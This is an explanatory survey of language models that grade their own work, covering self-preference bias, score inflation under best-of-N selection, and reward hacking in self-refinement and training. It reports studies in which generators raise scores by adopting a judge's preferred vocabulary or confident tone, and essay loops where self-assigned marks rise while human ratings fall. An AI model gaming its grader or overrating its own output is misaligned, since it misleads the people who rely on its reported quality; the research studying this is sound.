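# Language models that judge their own work: self-preference, score inflation and reward hacking

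## How one model comes to write and to judge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. It writes by drawing one fragment after another. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, and on the prompt, the text it starts from. The same model, with its weights unchanged, can therefore answer a question or grade an answer, depending on whether the prompt contains just the question or also an answer and a request for a grade.

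Developers can use one model to both write and grade answers in a loop, where the grade determines what happens to the answer or to the model itself. The model is the *generator* when it produces or revises an answer and the *judge* when it evaluates one. The judge's output is the *verdict*, which can be a score, an acceptance or rejection, or a preference between two answers.

The prompts that make a model judge its own work are short. In the self-refinement set-up of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the model writes a draft, then a program pastes the draft below the original question and adds an instruction to review it carefully and write an improved final version. In the same paper's self-rewarding set-up, the model grades its own answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric for the task, and a script extracts the score from the reply. *What Is Missing* (2026), which trains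 models on critiques of what an answer lacks, compares self-judging to a researcher revising a first draft. The comparison also applies to a drawback of self-judging, because if a misconception in the model's weights produced an error, it is still there when the model grades the answer.

### Why developers let a model grade itself

The usual alternative is to pay people to judge the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what goes wrong when models train on imperfect scores, describes human preferences as "expensive, noisy, and hard to observe". Raters may also lack the expertise to follow a long proof or the time to test a large program, and then they can report only whether the answer looks right.

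Developers now use this practice in large commercial models too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on a Chinese developer's model family, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It describes a single network that both answers and judges on tasks with no simple automatic check, and training improves it in both roles at once. DeepSeek says it chose this method because the conventional one needs extensive human annotation, while this one needs only a small, varied set. By the company's own assessment, the method also gives "highly robust scoring."

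Self-judging is appealing because it can take less computation than using a larger judge without giving much worse results. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model of 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) trained on its own judgments did nearly as well on four benchmarks of open-ended questions as it did when trained with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. This result covers only one small model and one training method.

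All of these methods rest on the assumption that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that many of them still rely on human-written prompts, a first round of supervised training or a grading format that people designed.

### Where the verdict acts

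A model can use its verdict to revise a single answer. It criticizes its draft, rewrites it and may repeat the cycle, all without changing its weights. The standard example is Self-Refine, a method from 2023. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but it lasts longer if the loop rewrites a standing instruction that the model will receive with every later question. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats this case separately because a bad instruction can spoil a whole class of answers.

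A judge can also choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers to the same question, the judge scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the generator, so the system can return only answers the generator could already produce, although a large N will turn up some that a user would otherwise almost never see.

The most lasting effect is on the weights. In reinforcement learning the verdict serves as a reward: the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually add a brake. The quantity to maximize is then

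average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference copy, and β sets the price of moving. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a separate model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. Other versions take it from an AI judge, or from a program that checks the answer. A model that trains on its own verdicts is a case of AI feedback in which the judge and the pupil share their weights.

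Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference copy's probabilities. The preferences may come from people or a judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model scores its own answers, and the highest- and lowest-scored ones form the pair.

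During training, a developer can freeze a copy of the model to act as judge, or let the current version grade itself throughout, in which case the judge changes whenever the weights are updated. *What Is Missing* compares both arrangements and hypothesizes that a changing judge gives less stable feedback, because every change in the generator also changes the critiques.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

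*True quality* is what the verdict should reflect. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they approximate it with human ratings or, in mathematics and similar fields, a known correct answer. *Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than equally good text by others. *Score inflation* means verdicts higher than true quality warrants, whether or not quality is also rising. *Reward hacking* is optimization that raises the score while true quality stays flat or falls. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a clear example in which the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training on small mathematics problems, while accuracy stayed at 0.20.

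Self-preference, score inflation and reward hacking can each occur without the other two. Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10, according to human raters. If the judge gives it 7 when the judge's own model wrote it, but gives 5 to an equally good answer from another model, the judge shows self-preference. No score is inflated, because none exceeds 7, and no reward is hacked, because nobody has optimized anything. If the judge instead adds two points to every answer's true score, whoever wrote it, every score is inflated, but the ranking is still correct and the top score still goes to the best answer. In a third case, the judge first scores the answer too low, at 5, and the generator learns to write in a more confident tone until the score reaches 7. The generator has hacked its reward because the answer is no better than before, even though the final score is correct and the judge treats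 all authors alike.

The three faults often occur together. Distinguishing them matters because a rising score, which developers see first, can come from any of them or from real improvement.

### Why the winning score is too high

Selection alone is enough to inflate scores, even if the judge has no self-preference and the generator isn't exploiting the judge. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest illustration, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero. If each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The same thing happens in best-of-N, where the top score can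 rise with N even when every candidate is equally good (Shah and Li, 2026, *Holdout Best-of-N*).

Usually the candidates do differ, and then selection buys some real quality along with the luck. Let

score = quality + error,

where quality varies from sample to sample with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and error does the same, independently, both following the normal bell curve. Variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The best of 16 answers therefore scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

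Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a high score is on average half quality and half error. A winning score of 2.5 reflects, on average, 1.25 of each. With 100 samples, the winner scores about 3.5, again half quality and half error on average. Neyman (2023) works through the same model in *How much do you believe your results?*, using medical trials instead of answers, and concludes that one should expect a benefit of 2 from a measured benefit of 4.

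So the winner's score is twice what it should be, but the winner is still much better than a typical answer. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 100 inflates the score further but also improves the answer, so inflation alone isn't evidence that answers are getting worse.

The even split depends on how noisy the judge is. In general, the share of a winning score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the share drops to a tenth. The best of 16 then scores about 5.6, of which only 0.56 is quality, so the noisier judge picks a worse winner but gives it a higher score.

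In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in working loops. Small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions with known answers. When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, its final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess shrank to between 1 and 5 points. The error came from luck in the choice of questions rather than poor judgment, but selection inflates the score in either case. Some of the improvement was real, since on one classification task at least three-quarters of the first rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction they replaced. Most later rewrites made the instruction worse.

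### What has to change for quality to fall

Under the bell-curve model, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score nearly always requires real quality as well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) replaces the bell curve with other distributions. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) With normal errors, the link between score and quality among the top scorers weakens, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, enormous errors are more common and the correlation among top scorers turns negative, so selecting harder makes the result worse.

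How much worse the top-scoring answers get depends on whether scoring errors are independent of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the expected quality of these answers returns to the level of the unoptimized model but goes no lower. An extreme score then comes almost entirely from error, which is unrelated to quality. Quality can fall below the unoptimized model's level only if the worst answers are the most likely to be hugely overestimated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can then be unlimited. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined, but they think independence probably fails in practice.

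A judge that grades from 0 to 1 cannot make an enormous error. That is less protection than it sounds, as a small worked example by Wahi makes plain. The generator has five possible answers:

| Answer | How often the generator writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

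The judge is off by at most a tenth on 96% of what the generator writes, so it would pass any ordinary accuracy check. A single sample has an average quality of 0.31. When the judge picks the best of eight, average quality rises to 0.68, because eight samples usually include C and seldom include E. With a thousand samples, E almost always turns up, the judge gives it full marks, and average quality drops to 0.10. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-N in general is open to reward hacking when the score is accurate only on typical samples. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, uses the term *extremal Goodhart* for this kind of failure, in which optimization leaves the range where the measure worked. It calls the ordinary loss under an imperfect measure *regressional Goodhart*.

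Quality is also at risk when the generator can repeatedly trigger the judge's errors. In the bell-curve model, the error on each answer is random, so the generator cannot reproduce it. But a real judge may overrate length, a confident tone or certain words, and a generator can give every answer these features. Wahi reports that in a production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

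Training makes it easier to exploit the judge than selection does. Best-of-N can select an answer that exploits the judge only if the model happens to produce one, while reinforcement learning can make such answers more likely until the model writes little else. Quality stays flat if the trick doesn't displace real work and falls if it does. Kwa and colleagues expect quality to fall when developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point. Once the reward is already large, they argue, giving up quality frees more room within that limit than exploiting the judge less often would.

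This arithmetic does not depend on who the judge is. If the judge is a separate model, an answer that exploits its errors gets around someone else's standard, but when one model does both jobs, it is less clear whose standard that is. The verdicts may express what the model values, in which case a generator that exploits them is looking for flaws in its own values. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that a well-built agent would have no motive to do this. Or a verdict may be just more text that the same weights produce under a grading prompt, in which case the training procedure, not the model, is finding and exploiting the model's mistakes as a grader.

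## Self-preference: when a judge favours its own text

When one model both writes and judges answers, it may grade its own too kindly. Experiments in 2024 seemed to confirm this for several well-known models. Work from 2026 traces most of the measured effect to other causes, but some of it remains, and one of the newest tests found self-preference in all eight models it covered. Researchers disagree partly because they have measured different things under the same name.

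### Measuring the bias

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer written by the judge's own model and one by another model. A reliable standard, such as a known correct answer, shows that the judge's own answer is better in 50 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 46 of those and in 14 of the other 50.

In total, the judge picks its own answer 60 times, although that answer deserved to win only 50 times. The excess of 10 is the 14 undeserved wins minus the 4 deserved wins that the judge missed. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, researchers often look only at pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse. In those pairs, the judge errs in its own favour 14 times out of 50, or 28%.

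A judge can wrongly pick its own answer 28% of the time without favouring its own text. Its answers are usually worse on questions that are hard for it, and a model that cannot answer a question often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one either. If it guesses, it will pick its own bad answer half the time. A researcher can separate bias from error by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from a different model and repeating the comparison. If the judge still picks the bad answer 22% of the time, only the remaining 6 percentage points are self-preference.

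Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias this way:

bias = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's equally bad answer),

where both bad answers compete against the same better one. Other papers use other measures, and the invented judge looks quite different under each of them:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
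|---|---|---|
| Excess wins | 60% − 50% | 10 points |
| Agreement with the standard when its own answer is better, minus agreement when it is worse | 92% − 72% | 20 points |
| Errors in its own favour | 14 ÷ 50 | 28% |
| Errors in its own favour, relative to errors in favour of others | 28% ÷ 22% | 1.27 |
| Errors in its own favour, minus errors in favour of others | 28% − 22% | 6 points |

Only the last two rows compare how the judge treats its own text with how it treats text by other people or models, as the definition of self-preference requires. Early studies often reported the plain share of wins, 60% here, which is cruder than any of these measures because it counts 46 correct decisions as favouritism. A strong model that judges its own answers against a weak model's should pick its own nearly every time.

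A judge may also prefer text written by language models in general. Such a judge would pick its own summary over a journalist's, but it would pick another model's summary over the journalist's just as often. This bias is harmful if readers prefer the journalist's summary, but it isn't self-preference. Labels can also affect scores. If the prompt says that the judge wrote an answer, the score may rise whether or not that is true. To isolate a preference for the text itself, researchers have to hide who wrote each answer.

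### Two early explanations

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human summaries. They then showed each model unlabelled pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written.

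The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This was necessary because Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the order changed, and even GPT-4 did so in 25%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognize their own work, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a trained version recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear.

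This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but does not show it. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers took this as a sign that their training procedure had not distorted the result. It could also mean that a common factor affects both scores, such as how confidently a model chooses between any two texts, which the recognition training increased.

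A larger gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that it had no measure of which summary was better. It had only indirect evidence that the preference was at least partly undeserved. When two models judged the same pairs, each tended to favour its own summary, and they could not both be right.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two models. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 points, which corresponds to the 20 points in the second row of the table, was the largest among eight models. Three of the eight had a negative gap, so they underrated their own answers.

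The 52-point gap probably overstates GPT-4's self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs used to calculate it. A judge that always favours the kind of answer people usually prefer will mostly agree with them on those 1,960 pairs and mostly disagree on the other 278, whoever wrote the answers. The measure does not test whether another judge would show the same gap on these pairs.

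Wataoka and colleagues propose that a judge favours its own text because the text is familiar, and that it would favour equally familiar text from any source. The judge would not need to recognize the text as its own. The researchers measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text is under a model's own probabilities. Text that resembles what the model would write has low perplexity. Of the six open models for which they could compute it, most rated low-perplexity answers more highly, and four did so more strongly than people did. At a given level of perplexity, whether the judge's own model had written the answer made little difference for most of the models. The explanation could not be tested on GPT-4, which had the largest gap, because its perplexities were not available.

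### Adding the missing comparison

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments, including the one on news summaries, and checked how often each judge picked other models' equally bad answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary error accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

On the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 picked its own inferior XSUM summary 47% of the time, but other models' inferior summaries about 70% of the time. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, after the researchers had tuned its instructions against a small set of human judgments. With this comparison, the experiment that made self-preference well known offers little support for it.

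Bias persisted elsewhere, mostly in the larger models. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that Llama 3.3 70B had answered wrongly, it preferred its own answer to a correct one 65% of the time, and 23 percentage points of that remained after the correction. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 62% and 19 points. Strong models get few of these questions wrong, so the two results rest on only 58 and 50 questions. The correction may also remove too much, because if a judge likes the other models' style as well as its own, the subtraction cancels the part of the preference common to both.

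### When a program can check the verdict

Judges can favour their own text even when the grading criteria are precise enough for a program to check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this. In one experiment, twelve judges read solutions to 177 programming problems and decided whether each solution would pass particular tests, 5,685 in all. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it passed if the program was its own as if an unrelated model had written it. Most of the other judges showed a smaller bias in the same direction.

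The criteria in a second benchmark, IFEval, are simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve judges were more lenient with their own failures on it, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Judges showed clearly more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one by one. This matters for training methods such as DPO when their preference pairs come from direct comparisons.

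Difficulty could explain GPT-5's ratio of 20, since the few errors in a strong model's code are hard to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the solutions into four groups by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and dropped to zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, a smaller model from the same company, the ratio fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains more of its result.

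Sorting problems by average difficulty cannot rule out errors that arise because a problem is especially hard for one model. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when judging that program. It would then pass the faulty code without any preference for its own work.

Results were mixed with subjective criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. A difference that large could decide a close ranking between leading models. The two Llama 4 judges were stricter about their own failures than about those of unrelated models.

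### A reanalysis that finds no premium

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separates a judge's preference for its own text from its preference for model-written text in general. It uses data from an experiment published by Laurito and colleagues in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person.

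The results form a grid for each subject, with the writers as rows and the judges as columns. Żatuchin treats each cell as a sum:

share of choices for the model's text = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium.

The writer effect accounts for text that appeals to every judge, and the judge effect accounts for one judge's general leaning towards model-written text. The premium applies only where a model judges its own descriptions, on the diagonal of the grid. Over 21,828 choices it was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin checked whether chance could produce such a figure by trying all 120 ways of assigning the judges to the writers as "own" model, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large.

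The preference the models shared was far larger. For products, each of the five models chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

This reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The film descriptions alone showed a premium of 5.4 points, but those data were too noisy to tell whether it was real. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product is a different task from grading an answer. Żatuchin also discloses a competing interest involving a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

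### What a label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections of story elements instead of prose. Ten models each picked 20 elements from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. They then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model responsible about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

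Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. The remaining difference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, so the result depends partly on excluding them. However, a second analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge also found no significant self-preference.

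When the researchers added labels, judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher if the prompt called it "your own selection" than if the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten judges shifted in this direction, and whether the label was true made no detectable difference. In a follow-up on research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score, so it doesn't simply make the judge more lenient.

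Panickssery and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024, when swapping the labels on XSUM summaries made both GPT models prefer the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Labels that don't name an author can also affect ratings. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, found that calling a poor cybersecurity plan "optimal" greatly improved its rating. Developers of self-refinement loops have reason to be careful, because a prompt that asks a model to check "your answer" labels the text as the model's own. It is not yet known whether neutral wording would remove the effect.

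### Current models on medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, report some of the clearest evidence that the bias is real. They had eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

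Revealing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the label effect in Chae and colleagues' experiment, but the two kinds of label differ. A product name has a reputation, and a judge may not connect the name with itself.

All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cannot explain why they disagree about it, but their different views on its content can. If two models differ over which treatment to recommend, each will write an answer that fits its own view and then rank that answer highly. The measure compares the judges with one another and not with a physician's verdict, so it cannot distinguish a judge that favours its own text from one that applies the same view when writing and judging.

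### Which claims hold up

Consistency of this kind would reconcile many of the results. The self-preference premium is too small to detect in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, where the descriptions all present the same facts about the same product, and in the story selections, which have no right answer. It appears in medicine and programming, where an answer contains the model's own conclusions and mistakes. But consistency cannot be the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues reached the same findings, though with more statistical noise, when they repeated their analysis using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's.

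Style probably also contributes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which uses a panel of three outside models as its standard, reports that the style of the answers and the judge's training data both influence the bias. According to Żatuchin's literature review, rewriting both answers in the same style cut the bias by a third to a half in that study.

With these controls, language models do not generally favour their own text. Several show no bias or a bias against it. Without the controls, the figures include ordinary judging errors and cases where the judge's own answer deserved to win. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight overrated their own answers and nine underrated them.

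The evidence does support the narrower claim that some models overrate their own answers on some tasks, occasionally by enough to change a ranking. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias with image captions. All twelve models it tested rated their own captions above average, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each writer's average score. The paper reports the effect in standard deviations, which show how unusual a judge's score is but not how many points the bias adds.

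The bias also extends to related models. Koyama and colleagues found that models in some families favour each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 extra points, even though no judge scored its own output. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge must recognize its own work to favour it, unless the judge mistakes a related model's text for its own.

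The causes remain unsettled. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognize its own output, and to the output's length, than to perplexity. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have raised the scores of a model's own story selections, but it did not. The evidence for the label effect is stronger than the evidence for either explanation, because the researchers changed only the label and the score changed.

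### Why a shared taste is enough

Many self-judging loops compare a model's outputs only with each other. In best-of-N sampling, or when a model trains on pairs of its own answers, self-preference raises every candidate's score by the same amount, so it cannot change which one is chosen.

A judge's preference for certain kinds of text does not cancel out when it compares two of its own answers, because the answers differ in how well they fit that preference. Suppose a plain answer deserves 7 points and a more polished one deserves 6. The judge adds 1 point to each because both are its own, and 2 more to the second for its polish, so the worse answer wins 9 to 8. Removing the bonus for its own text still leaves the worse answer ahead, 8 to 7, while removing only the bonus for polish puts the better answer ahead, 8 to 7.

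Training on such verdicts would reward polish over quality even if Żatuchin is right that judges give their own model's text no extra credit. Using a different model as the judge helps little when it has the same preferences, as all five models did when judging GPT-4's product descriptions.

A judge's preference for familiar text could be particularly troublesome when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts. Among the model's own answers, the judge would favour the most predictable ones. Training would make those answers more probable, which lowers their perplexity, so the judge would favour them more in the next round. This is a prediction from Wataoka and colleagues' results, since they did not train a model on such verdicts.

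Self-preference bias matters when a loop compares the model's answer with something external, such as a fixed pass mark or a human-written alternative. For the hypothetical judge, a bias of 6 points means accepting three extra bad answers out of every 50. In self-refinement, wrongly accepting a draft can also end the revision too early, and the bias can grow from one round to the next.

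## Rising scores in self-refinement without training

When the score rises during self-refinement, either the answer has improved or the judge overrates it more than before. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found both. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and only a few results from 2026 apply to current models.

### One round of Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and standard form. A program sends three kinds of prompt to the same model. The first asks for a draft, the second shows the model that draft and asks for feedback, and the third provides the task, draft and feedback and asks for a new version. In one example, the task is to write code that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model's draft adds them one at a time. In its feedback, the model says this is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it then uses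 in the new version.

The program then asks for feedback on the new version. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. The user receives the last version.

The prompts also include examples of useful feedback, which identifies a specific fault and a remedy. When rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with this specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making code faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5 with specific feedback and 24.8 with none.

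### What it improved

Madaan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks and report an average gain of about 20 points. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First draft | With Self-Refine | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 | Preferences of people or GPT-4 |
| Reversing sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 | Preferences of people or GPT-4 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | Preferences of people or GPT-4 |
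| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Variable names, rated by GPT-4 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 | Automatic check |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | Automatic check |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | Known answers |

Some of these gains depend on GPT-4's judgments of its own text. Madaan and colleagues report that these judgments correlated with people's at 68% to 82%, depending on the task. Better evidence comes from their blind comparisons, in which people preferred ChatGPT's refined answers to all four answers it had written without feedback. The gain therefore did not come only from having several attempts.

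Math scores hardly improved because the model seldom detected its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good, but it solved only about 75% of the problems, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, scores rose by more than 5 points.

The method also needs a model that can follow its prompts. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often repeated its first answer even when the researchers supplied correct feedback.

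### Reviewing an answer can make it worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested four models on questions with known answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds, with no information about whether it had been right. Accuracy after the second round was lower than at the start for every model on every test. Some of the results, in percent:

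| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, school mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

The size of the loss varies widely. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points amounts to only three of the 200 mathematics problems it answered. GPT-3.5 lost nearly half of its correct answers on the common-sense test, where the wrong options often look relevant and a request to review may push the model to pick another one. The loss also depended on the prompt's wording. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics fell to 43.5% after one round when the prompt said that the answer could be either correct or incorrect and asked for serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to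 verify the answer and explain. Some of the loss may therefore come from models treating a request for review as a hint that the answer is wrong.

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests because their loops stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct answer. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Such a loop can never change a correct answer to a wrong one, so even random guesses would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

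Huang and colleagues also found that in Self-Refine's task of using many given concepts, the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1. The improvement Self-Refine reported on this task had come from better instructions. This does not explain the gains on dialogue or acronyms, which they did not retest.

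A fair comparison must also account for computation. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine among the methods that use more computation on each answer, and the same computation could produce more independent answers instead. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent responses.

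Not everyone accepts their conclusion, as the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) makes clear.

### The essay experiment

A developer can check a revised mathematics solution against a known answer, but may have only the judge's score for a revised essay. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with people's ratings.

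The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both judge and generator. As judge, it commented on an essay and gave marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, as well as an overall mark. As generator, it used the comments and marks to rewrite the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. Each new version replaced the previous one, even if it got a lower mark.

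Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier exchange the judge and the generator could see. Each saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, there were 92 sequences of revisions per model.

Three people from a pool of 23 rated each essay using the same rubric as the model. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities, and all had passed a trial round. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could compare a revision with its earlier drafts. The researchers also had the same model judge each essay without seeing the earlier exchange.

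GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave similar marks to the original essays. Reward hacking appeared over the following rounds, as GPT-3.5's marks rose and then levelled off while the human ratings stalled and fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 judged the essays from scratch, its marks stayed close to the human ones.

The history settings made a difference:

| Rounds seen by the generator | Rounds seen by the judge | Gap between GPT-3.5's marks and human ratings |
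|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The amount of history alone cannot explain this pattern, because the last two settings provide more of it than the first.

Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which human ratings kept rising along with GPT-3.5's. In the others, human ratings stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few revisions. GPT-4 inflated its ratings less. They exceeded the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings then began to catch up.

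### Why the judge became more generous

Pan and colleagues suggest that the generator and the judge take the same shortcuts because they are the same model. If GPT-3.5 applies a mistaken standard for depth in an essay, it will write a revision that meets that standard and then give it a high score. They also suggest that the two roles are more likely to misapply the rubric in the same way when they share a conversation history.

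The fresh judge's results count against the simplest version of this explanation. That judge had the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses, but it did not overrate the revised essays. Something in the earlier exchange must have raised the marks. Shared shortcuts could still contribute, but only if the earlier exchange makes the judge more likely to use them.

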